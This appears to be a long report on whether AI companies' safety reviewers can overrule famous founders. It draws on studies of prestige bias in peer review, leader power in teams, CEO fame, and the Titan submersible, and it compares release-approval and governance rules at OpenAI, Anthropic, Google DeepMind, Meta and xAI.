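*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports a test on 500 submissions to a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Nearly every paper had four reviewers, two of whom could see the authors' names and employers. Authors counted as famous if they had at least three papers at earlier editions of the conference and at least 100 publications overall.

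When reviewers could see the names, a paper's odds of a favourable review were 1.63 times as high if it had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if it came from a top university, and 2.10 times as high if it had an author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a paper with a 25% chance of a favourable review has odds of one to three. Multiplying those odds by 1.63 raises the chance to about 35%, and multiplying them by 2.10 raises it to about 41%. These effects are smaller than the one for Smith, but the famous authors here were mostly well known within one field, and the estimate covers 81 papers instead of one.

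Reviewers who could see authors' names were no more generous on average than those who couldn't, and their reports were about as long, but they favoured different papers. A company that checked only its safety reviewers' average strictness or report length could therefore miss this kind of bias.

The conference randomly assigned reviewers to the two groups, but not papers to reviewers. Reviewers bid for papers they wanted to read, and those who saw names bid for about a fifth fewer papers and favoured papers from top institutions. Someone who chose a paper because they admired its author might have liked it on its merits, not because of the name. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have published concerns about the experiment's design and methods. The comparison ended before the conference's final decisions, so it cannot show how many famous authors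 had papers accepted because of their names.

Earlier experiments summarised by Tomkins and colleagues had more mixed results. In one, 119 reviewers for an orthopaedics journal assessed an invented paper attributed to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and those who saw the names judged it more favourably. In another, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to review with or without authors' names. She found no significant difference for authors at the top or bottom institutions, but those at middling institutions did better when reviewers saw their names.

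The most notorious of these studies is also among the hardest to interpret. Peters and Ceci took twelve papers that prestigious psychologists had already published and resubmitted them to the same journals under invented names from obscure institutions. Editors or reviewers recognised three of them. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often for serious flaws in method. The rejections suggest that prestige mattered, but nobody resubmitted the papers under their original names for comparison, so some of the eight might have failed under any name. When a leading machine learning conference later sent some submissions through two parallel reviews, the results implied that only 38% to 64% of the accepted papers would be accepted if the committee chose again.

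*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 71 computer science conferences and finds that newcomers had a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names. This fits the experiments, although conferences that hide names may differ in other ways. According to *The present and future of peer review*, a survey of this research, such biases depend heavily on context. The figure for one Nobel laureate therefore can't be assumed to hold for a chief executive.

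### Whether hiding names helps

Huber and colleagues conclude that journals should at least hide authors' and reviewers' identities from each other. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022), however, reports that hiding names reduced prestige bias by less than one would hope, and that reviewers of the same paper disagreed more when names were hidden.

The greater disagreement here may be partly an improvement, although more disagreement is usually a bad sign in a measurement. Reviewers who all know a famous name have a reason to agree that has nothing to do with the work. Similarly, if four members of a safety committee each approve a release mainly because they trust the leader proposing it, their agreement looks like four independent checks, but they are probably all wrong if the leader is wrong.

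When anonymity is voluntary, the people whose names matter most seem less likely to choose it. IOP Publishing, a large publisher of physics journals, began urging authors to remove their names from submissions but did not require it. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations*, which covers 156,015 submissions to 57 of its journals, found that more prestigious first authors were less likely to remove their names.

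Even compulsory anonymity can fail. According to work that Tomkins and colleagues cite, software has identified who wrote 40% to 50% of anonymous papers, and about 80% when the authors had at least 100 earlier publications. The American Economic Association stopped hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2011, partly because anonymity was difficult to maintain and partly so that reviewers could spot conflicts of interest. Reviewers at an AI company could work out who wants to release its main model even without software.

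A company might have more success by controlling when reviewers learn what a leader wants. At the data mining conference, reviewers who had scored papers without seeing the authors' names learned the names before the final discussion. They then changed 41 scores, while reviewers who had known the names all along changed 32. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither group made larger changes than the other. This is weak evidence because the numbers are small, but it fits the idea that people who have committed to a judgement do not readily revise it after seeing a famous name. Members of a group like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could write down their view of the test results before hearing what the chief executive prefers. They might still guess that preference, but they would leave a record of what they thought before anyone pressured them.

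### Speaking up in teams and hospitals

Unlike referees, who work alone and send their objections to an editor, safety reviewers often have to object in a meeting with the leader in the room. In *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013) ran three experiments on such meetings. They argue that a leader who feels powerful talks more, that the others conclude their views aren't wanted, and that the team makes worse decisions because its members don't share what they know.

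The researchers asked some people to write a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone else, in order to make them feel powerful. In the first experiment, 20 teams of students played a computer simulation of an expedition up Mount Everest, in which each member had different information about weather, health or supplies. Teammates estimated that leaders who had written about power talked 33% of the time and other leaders 19%. Teams whose leaders had written about power achieved 59% of their goals, compared with 76% for the other teams.

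The second experiment separated the feeling of power from the title of leader. Each of 48 three-person teams tried to solve a murder mystery whose clues were divided among the members. One person in each team first wrote about either power or a trip to the supermarket, and in half the teams that person also wore a name tag reading "LEADER". Among teams whose leader wore the tag, 75% found the murderer if the leader had written about the supermarket, compared with 25% if the leader had written about power. Without the tag, the writing task made no significant difference. Teammates rated people who had written about power as slightly more domineering whether or not they wore the tag, but those people took up more of the conversation only if they wore it.

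That result would matter for AI companies because it suggests that formal power and a leader's sense of importance do more harm together than either does alone. A celebrated chief executive has a title and many occasions to feel powerful. But nobody in these teams was famous or had a past success that might have earned the others' trust. The experiment is about formal power and a sense of importance, which are only part of what makes a figurehead hard to challenge.

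The third experiment tested a remedy. Thirty-eight teams of four had to choose a chief financial officer, and the best candidate looked bad until members pooled what they knew. Some leaders read a reminder that everyone had something unique to contribute and that hearing all views could be critical. Without the reminder, none of the teams whose leaders felt powerful chose correctly, compared with 56% of the other teams. With it, 60% of the teams whose leaders felt powerful and 50% of the others chose correctly, which was not a statistically significant difference. However, each group had only nine or ten teams, and the test of whether the reminder changed the effect of power fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

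Tost and colleagues point out that all three tasks required people to share information, and that a commanding leader might do better in a crisis or when the leader knows far more than everyone else. A founder with deep technical knowledge could claim to be such a leader. But safety reviews mostly combine evidence from people who ran different tests, which is close to what these teams had to do.

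Another reason for caution about this paper is that Francesca Gino, one of its three authors, also co-authored four papers that the researchers behind the blog Data Colada alleged in 2023 to contain falsified data. Gino denies falsifying data, and this paper was not among the four. Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino’s Research* describes how a group of her co-authors then set up a project to review her studies. Their website, Many Co-Authors, lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for all three of this paper's experiments, after both other authors answered its questions. The site publishes such answers without checking them, and involvement in collecting data is not evidence of wrongdoing. The findings still need confirmation by a team that collects its own data.

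In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), Hofling and colleagues had a man telephone hospital nurses on duty and introduce himself as a doctor they had never met. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug, although the label on the bottle put the maximum daily dose at 10. The pills were harmless. Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give them, and an observer stopped those nurses before they reached the patient.

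The caller's only authority was a job title he claimed over the telephone. A job title alone can therefore produce the kind of obedience that one might attribute to a chief executive's fame.

Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with two changes. They used Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and let the nurses talk to colleagues as they normally would. This time only two of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. Because both conditions changed at once, it is unclear which mattered more. In a safety review, reviewers who understand the test results and can discuss them with one another before facing the leader should likewise be harder to overrule by rank alone.

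### Award winners, founders and powerful chief executives

Experiments can show that people treat a prominent person differently, but they last minutes or weeks and little depends on the outcome. Studies of companies cover years of real decisions, but researchers rarely observe what happened inside the boardroom, so they have to infer it from profits, share prices and pay.

Malmendier and Tate, in *Superstar CEOs* (2009), studied American chief executives before and after they won prestigious awards from business magazines and other organisations. An award makes a person more famous without changing their abilities, so awards offer a way to measure the effect of fame. But winners tend to receive them after an unusually good run, which would usually end anyway. Malmendier and Tate therefore compared each winner with a chief executive who had seemed about equally likely to win but hadn't.

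The winners' companies went on to perform worse than the matched losers' companies and worse than they had before, but the winners' pay rose. The winners also spent more time on outside work, such as writing books and sitting on other companies' boards, and their firms showed more signs of managing reported earnings to look better. These effects were strongest in companies with weak governance. This suggests that fame does the most damage where directors and shareholders can do little to push back, and that a company can limit the damage by strengthening governance, without finding a less famous leader.

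Fahlenbrach's *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (2009) found that about 11% of the largest public companies in the United States had a founder as chief executive. An investor who invested equally in these companies from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten the benchmark by 8.3% a year, or by 4.4% after allowing for differences between the companies, their industries and their leaders. Founder-led companies also spent more on research and on buildings and equipment.

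Some of that advantage may come from selection. A founder who runs a company badly is likely to lose the job, or the company, long before it becomes one of the largest in the country, so those who remain are the successes. The same is true of the founders who lead today's big AI developers. The finding is also compatible with Malmendier and Tate's, because a founder can be good for the business and still perform worse after becoming famous. Malmendier and Tate measured the effect of a leader's growing fame, while Fahlenbrach compared people who had built a company with people who hadn't.

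Neither study measured safety, and share prices are a poor substitute for it. Investors may reward a company for releasing a product early even if outsiders bear part of the risk, as the previous section explained. *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), by Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, offers a more useful clue. It examined how much companies' results varied rather than how good they were on average. It classed chief executives as more powerful if they had founded the company, held several of its top titles or were the only executive on the board. Share returns varied more at companies with such leaders.

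The proposed explanation is that when several people have to agree on a decision, they tend to settle on something moderate, because each can talk the others out of extremes. If one person decides, the company gets both that person's best ideas and worst mistakes. Causation may also partly run the other way, since a company in a volatile business may be more inclined to keep a strong founder in charge.

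That extra variation could matter for safety even if powerful leaders make decisions that are just as good on average. In an invented example, each release has a safety margin, the average margin is 10, and a serious accident happens if the margin falls below zero. If margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, about 0.6% of releases end in an accident. With a standard deviation of 6, about 4.8% do, nearly eight times as many. Share returns may not vary for the same reasons as safety decisions, but the example shows why a founder's excellent average record isn't enough to decide whether reviewers can relax.

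### The Titan submersible

In June 2023 the submersible *Titan* imploded while descending to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people on board. The pilot, Stockton Rush, was the co-founder, chief executive and public face of OceanGate, which built and operated the submersible, and he had the final say on whether it was safe.

The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation concluded in its August 2025 report that the deaths had been preventable. It attributed them to OceanGate's inadequate procedures for designing, certifying, maintaining and inspecting the hull, which was made of carbon fibre, an unusual material for such depths. No independent body had certified the vessel. OceanGate relied heavily on sensors meant to warn of damage, but after they recorded signs of trouble in 2022, the company failed to investigate properly and kept using the hull.

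Investigators also said that the firing of senior staff, and the fear of more, discouraged people from raising safety concerns. David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, wrote a critical inspection report in January 2018 and lost his job soon afterwards. He complained to the federal agency that protects whistleblowers. OceanGate sued him, accusing him of revealing confidential information, and they later settled. After the Coast Guard's report, the company offered condolences and said that it had shut down operations and cooperated with the inquiry.

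OceanGate only partly met the first condition for a working review and met none of the others. Lochridge had information and was willing to object, but he couldn't stop the dives, and he lost his job after objecting. The staff who stayed had the sensor data, but the company didn't analyse it properly. These employees had also seen what happened to people who complained.

Formal power can explain most of this, since any chief executive who can fire critics can frighten the rest. Rush's standing seems to have mattered more outside the company. The Coast Guard found that OceanGate used its favourable reputation, intimidation and exemptions for scientific work to avoid regulatory scrutiny. That is closer to shielding, because an unknown operator with the same experimental hull might have found it harder to avoid scrutiny.

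Rush died aboard *Titan*, which suggests that sharing the danger isn't enough to make a leader's decisions safe. The theories in the previous section put much of the blame on leaders and investors who don't suffer the consequences of their mistakes, but Rush risked his own life. He appears to have believed that *Titan* was safe, and he lacked someone able to stop him when he was wrong.

The Coast Guard investigated the OceanGate accident because people died, so this single case can show how a founder's control over safety may defeat a review, but not how often that happens.

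### What carries over to AI developers

None of these researchers studied an AI developer, where the effect of a leader's name could differ. It could be larger, because journal referees had nothing to fear from Vernon Smith and his name still changed their advice, while an employee whose salary, shares and career depend on a chief executive has more reason to be lenient. It could also be smaller, because referees are unpaid and may rely on a name to save time. Safety reviewers are paid to look for problems, can find test results that conflict with a leader's claims, and may have to explain themselves if a model causes harm. They can also see whether the leader's earlier assurances proved true.

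An author always wants the paper accepted, but a founder may want to hold a model back. None of the experiments tested whether a famous name protects a warning from rejection as well as it protects a reassurance.

In the experiments, people scrutinised some work less closely when a prominent name was attached. Companies with powerful leaders have more variable results, as one would expect if fewer colleagues corrected those leaders' mistakes. These findings are consistent with each other, but none of the studies followed a decision from a lenient review to a bad outcome. The company studies measured outcomes but not how closely decisions were reviewed, and the peer review experiments didn't establish which papers deserved to be published.

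An AI developer could close part of that gap by running an experiment with its own staff. For the kinds of safety proposals that many people make, such as requests to let employees use a model early or to loosen a product limit, it could randomly vary whether reviewers see who made them. It could then check whether proposals from prominent people pass more often and whether they later cause more trouble. This wouldn't work for flagship releases, because they are too rare and everyone knows who sponsors them. For those decisions, outsiders have to rely on rules about who can overrule whom and records of what people did when they disagreed.

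## What the companies' written rules let leaders decide

Two sets of documents help show whether a safety reviewer could overrule a founder. Charters, share terms and agreements with regulators determine who elects the directors and who can dismiss the chief executive. The safety frameworks that AI developers publish describe who judges a model's risks and who approves its release. A founder may have a role under both, by holding votes and by being the executive who decides on the release.

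The table lists the main powers that five developers' written rules give their leaders. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic describe the rules as of November 2026, and the other three are based on frameworks from 2025.

| Company | Who controls the votes | Who approves a release | Who can reverse it | Who can change the safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes every director | The chief executive or a delegate | The SSC or the board | Management, though the SSC can require changes |
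| Anthropic | Seven founders jointly on general matters; the LTBT for four of seven board seats | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge the safeguards; the prospectus is unclear on the release itself | The board, under its general authority | The board, after consulting the LTBT |
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through super-voting shares in Alphabet | A governance body inside Google | Nobody named | Google |
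| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, through super-voting shares | A leadership team | Nobody named | Meta |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | Nobody named | Nobody named | xAI |

Where a framework doesn't name a decision-maker, ordinary company law applies. Management runs the business, the board supervises management, and whoever controls the votes chooses the board.

### OpenAI's chief executive and the committee that can stop him

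OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company's leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so the group cannot block a release. But it can record its disagreement, and a chief executive who rejected its advice would know that the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these decisions, might ask why.

The framework restricts what the chief executive may approve. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has "sufficiently" minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, as Astra did in cybersecurity, the promise also covers development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. A reviewer can cite these promises to anyone, including Altman. But the company's leaders, who also want to sell the product, judge what counts as "sufficiently".

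The current published version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised clearer guidance on how it evaluates, governs and discloses risks. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. A reviewer who wanted to hold OpenAI to its original requirements might then have to argue about a rival's model as well as OpenAI's own.

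Management can also rewrite the Preparedness Framework, and was doing so in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Three months earlier, OpenAI (2026) had called that framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It did so when it published a companion document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new laws. The rule that material changes must go to the SSC with published reasons applies only to the Frontier Governance Framework.

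The SSC's own authority is harder for management to change. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Stokel-Walker reports that the OpenAI Foundation kept control and a 26% stake. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change on several conditions. These protect the Foundation's control over the choice of directors and the SSC's power to halt releases, and they keep the committee within the Foundation. The SSC's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, and may observe the company's board meetings. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

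Under the rule about the mission, OpenAI's directors can't disregard harm to outsiders, but they can still give in to a figurehead. A director who believes that OpenAI can't achieve its mission without Altman could treat his departure as damage to the mission and let him have his way.

The two boards also overlap. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director, including Altman, sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the SSC. A director on both boards might support a launch plan at a company meeting and later, on the Foundation's board, supervise the committee that could stop it. That director would know the plan well. Someone who sits only on the Foundation's board has fewer commercial loyalties but may know less, which is presumably why the conditions let Kolter observe company meetings.

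Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. He is an AI safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on making language models follow human intentions, and he was among the first trustees of Anthropic's LTBT. Like Kolter, he can observe the company's board but has no vote there. He is the second Foundation director who can interpret a technical safety report without relying on management. Ellen Aprill, the tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. She also pointed out that outsiders can hardly tell how well the company is governed, because it has to disclose so little.

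### Anthropic's founders and its trust

The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus gave its founders no special voting rights. Control lay with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chose most of the directors, and a later draft added a special share for the founders, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of the prospectus, describes a single "Class F" share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders, holds the share.

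In the filing, the company explains this arrangement by describing the founders themselves as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

The share pays no dividends, and issuing more stock does not dilute it. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders could give away 98% and still keep their say over the controlling vote. Bebchuk and Kastiel warned about founders whose votes outlast their financial stake. But a founder with less money in the company has less to gain from rushing out a model to please the stock market, so the gap between votes and financial stake could help or hurt safety.

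Dario Amodei can't direct the Class F votes alone. The founders decide by majority, with one vote each, so he needs three of the other six. Any influence beyond his own vote depends on his standing with those colleagues, who left OpenAI around the same time he did and include his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes follow the split among holders of Class A shares, which the public can buy. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder will hold about 3.2% of the Class A shares after the listing, for a total of about 22%. Each founder's own shares also carry 1.6% of the company's total votes, so if all seven agree, they can cast about 61% of the total, including the Class F votes.

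The founders' share lapses if Founder LLC goes 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders. It has no fixed end date, so it could last for decades. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms after it lapses, which makes it harder for new shareholders to replace the board quickly.

The trust holds another single share, Class T, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the trust to insulate the five trustees from any financial interest in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company picked the first trustees, and serving trustees choose new ones, much as the directors of a non-profit hospital do. The trustees must also consult the company on certain matters.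 Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way was a gamble on their character.

Four of the trust's seats were filled in late October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, chairs it. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the group looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. None of the four made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic lists it among the fields it wants trustees to come from. They would probably need outside help to challenge Amodei's account of a technical risk.

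The trustees' day-to-day influence is advisory. Anthropic describes them as advising the board and management on critical decisions, especially about the risks and social effects of AI. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They also cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They would have to choose directors prepared to do it.

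The trust can elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, which gives it a majority only if it fills all four seats. In early October it had elected three (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and left one seat vacant. The other three directors were the Amodei siblings and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's account of the charter in force before the listing, reports that the chief executive could break a tie. If the trust's three directors had voted to block a release and the other three had supported it, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could have decided the matter. The trust could have prevented that by filling the vacancy.

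Hastings, the Netflix co-founder whose repeated re-election Hamdani and Kastiel described, is the lead independent director. Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Daniela Amodei is on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies", in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors.

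The trust itself might not survive a serious dispute. Anthropic's original arrangements let large supermajorities of shareholders change the trust without its consent, and the full trust agreement is not public. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust under the new share structure. Employees other than the founders receive "Class E" shares, which carry votes on a few protected matters. If he is right, employees loyal to Anthropic's founders could vote with them against the trust, whereas OpenAI's employees had no vote on Altman's dismissal in 2023 and had to threaten to leave.

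The prospectus gives detail about directors but doesn't make clear who decides whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a passage in which the company warns investors that it may discover a model's capabilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain it at great expense. The warning protects Anthropic from a complaint that it hid the risk, but it doesn't make anyone inside the company responsible for ordering the withdrawal.

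### The Responsible Scaling Policy and the pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contains its rules on individual models. Under the version that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. They share the reports on its capabilities and safeguards with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) before going ahead. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

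Anthropic requires two executives to make the decision, while OpenAI requires one. The value of this apparent extra check depends on who the second person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is. Sam McCandlish was the first to hold the role, and Jared Kaplan took over in 2024. Both are co-founders with a vote on the Class F share. A co-founder is harder to dismiss than a hired risk manager and may speak more freely to Amodei, but has also worked closely with him for years and may share his blind spots.

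Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, included a pledge to stop training more capable models if it could not yet make them safe. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge in that form. Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was significantly ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It no longer promises to pause if it lacks such a lead.

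Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that governments had not adopted the kind of rules it had hoped its policy would encourage, and that tests were worse than expected at showing whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Kaplan said that a pause by Anthropic alone wouldn't help anyone if its competitors were racing ahead.

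In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and to issue a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. These documents should give reviewers more information, but the new policy weakens their authority. Under the old pledge, an employee could argue that training had to stop because the model had crossed a threshold and the safeguards were not ready, regardless of what Amodei thought of the competition. Now the employee also has to show that Anthropic is far enough ahead, and Amodei, as chief executive, knows more about that than almost anyone else in the company.

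Anthropic's defenders could reply that a pledge the company would never have kept was a poor check. Managers facing a real threshold might have been tempted to interpret the test results generously to avoid stopping. A policy that openly lets leaders weigh the competition may at least produce a more honest argument. But such a policy depends much more on leaders' judgement, and other companies can use the same reasoning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warned before version 3.0 that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the industry.

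### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, because their shares carry ten votes each. Neither has a formal role in approving models. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a dangerous capability level, its developers must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google makes the model generally available only after a suitable governance body has found the safety case adequate. The 2025 framework's examples of such bodies include DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis.

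A council gives reviewers more formal authority than an advisory group, because a release needs its approval. But Google can choose which body is suitable, and the framework names no one outside management who can reverse the result. If Brin disagreed with a council about a launch, he could not directly overrule it as a shareholder, though he and Page could elect directors who would change the management. More likely, he would tell people what he thought, and his opinion would carry weight because he co-founded Google.

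At Meta, Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and holds a majority of the shareholder votes. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, sorts models by risk. The company stops development if it cannot reduce a critical risk, and it does not release a model whose risk is still high. Before a release, product or research leaders review the remaining risk, and a leadership team can ask for more tests, require further safeguards or approve the model. Zuckerberg has no special role in that process, but everyone involved ultimately reports to him. If the team refused to approve a model, he could replace the team, and no shareholder or director could stop him.

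Outside shareholders have little chance of changing this. Activist investors spent years trying to get child safety considered at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over the same issue. Legal 500 mentions a recent Delaware lawsuit over a reorganisation of Meta's shares that would preserve Zuckerberg's control. Whether or not the court finds the plan lawful, the case shows that share terms alone can determine whether a founder keeps or loses formal power, even if his reputation stays the same.

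xAI, now part of SpaceX, has the least specific rules. In its Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, the company says that it intends to designate "risk owners" who will deal with particular risks, and that it may shut a system down in an emergency. It doesn't identify who approves a release or who could overturn the approval. Musk is chief executive of SpaceX, and its recent stock market listing concentrated power in him, according to The Straits Times, which contrasts this with Anthropic's seven founders. An xAI employee who objected to a launch would have no written procedure to appeal to if Musk disagreed.

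Founder control is common among technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, Lichtenberg reports, citing Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years as public companies, while those with a single class have trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 points. Investors may therefore see little reason to resist founder control. But the most promising companies can most easily persuade investors to accept it, so the figures don't show that it caused the better returns.

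### How outside graders score the frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, has graded these documents in more detail than anyone else. Its researchers compared the frameworks of twelve developers with practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They used 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which means who decides and who checks the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives each company a score on every criterion, along with the quotations that support the score and a suggested improvement.

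Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. On governance the median was 20%, but a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 75%, a wider gap than in the other three areas. Nobody yet knows how to measure some risks of advanced AI, but companies in other industries have employed risk officers and auditors for decades, so AI developers could borrow much of the governance they lack.

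| | Median | Score with the best practice of every peer |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

The scores on individual criteria are more useful for judging who can challenge a leader. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% each for mentioning something similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The researchers also found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto, and noted that most companies use phrases such as "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. A reviewer can't easily prove that a leader has broken a rule worded that way.

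Anthropic's 75% should be read cautiously. A company scores higher on this criterion by describing the post in detail, and the person in Anthropic's post is a founder, with a stake in the founders' shared project that a bank's risk officer normally doesn't have. The scores also predate version 3.0 of the RSP, so they don't reflect the change to the pledge.

The governance criteria also cover risk culture, including "tone from the top", or whether senior leaders make it clear that they take risk seriously. This is hard to grade from a document, because a founder can sign a framework that praises open disagreement and still react angrily when someone disagrees. The researchers acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments were present and not how good they were, that scoring involved judgement, and that companies may not do what they have written down. The Future of Life Institute's AI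 Safety Index grades companies' safety practices more broadly, using 33 indicators in six areas, so its grades are not directly comparable with the framework scores.

### Powers on paper and powers in use

In November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the chaos at OpenAI could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. But a reader of OpenAI's documents would not have predicted the chaos there either. The documents let its directors dismiss Altman and did not require them to make money for investors. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote on the dismissal, but it joined the pressure that brought him back.

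Anthropic has taken precautions against some of this influence. Amazon, Google and other strategic partners mostly hold "Class N" shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them. But Microsoft didn't need votes to put pressure on OpenAI in 2023. A partner that supplies Anthropic with money or computing power could apply pressure in the same way, and so could a founder who threatened to leave.

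Under the documents, if four directors chosen by the LTBT voted to stop a release, the founders could not use their 50.1% to remove those directors. The documents don't establish whether the four would vote that way if Amodei, the other founders and much of the staff thought the release was safe. It would also be hard to tell from the outside whether the directors had given in, because a director's decision not to call a vote doesn't appear in the minutes.

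The power to halt a release may have an effect even if nobody uses it. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee never halts a release, its members may be too deferential to Altman, or his staff may know what the committee would reject and fix those problems before sending it the launch plan. The public record of approvals would look the same in either case. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need earlier versions of launch plans, the committee's questions about them, and a list of the changes management made in response.

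## OpenAI from 2022 to 2024 in testimony and internal records

No such papers are public for the Safety and Security Committee, but testimony and internal records describe how OpenAI reviewed its models before the committee existed. In the spring of 2026, several of Sam Altman's former colleagues testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. That April, *The New Yorker* published *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, for which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people and read internal memos, notes and messages. The testimony and the article cover three disputes about safety reviews, as well as a contested promise of computing power and Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023.

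Farrow and Marantz drew on about seventy pages of material that Ilya Sutskever compiled for OpenAI's board and more than 200 pages connected with Dario Amodei, including notes he kept while working at OpenAI. They found no single decisive item in either collection, but they describe a long run of alleged deceptions, many of them small. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), people close to Altman had privately doubted whether he was the right person to lead the company.

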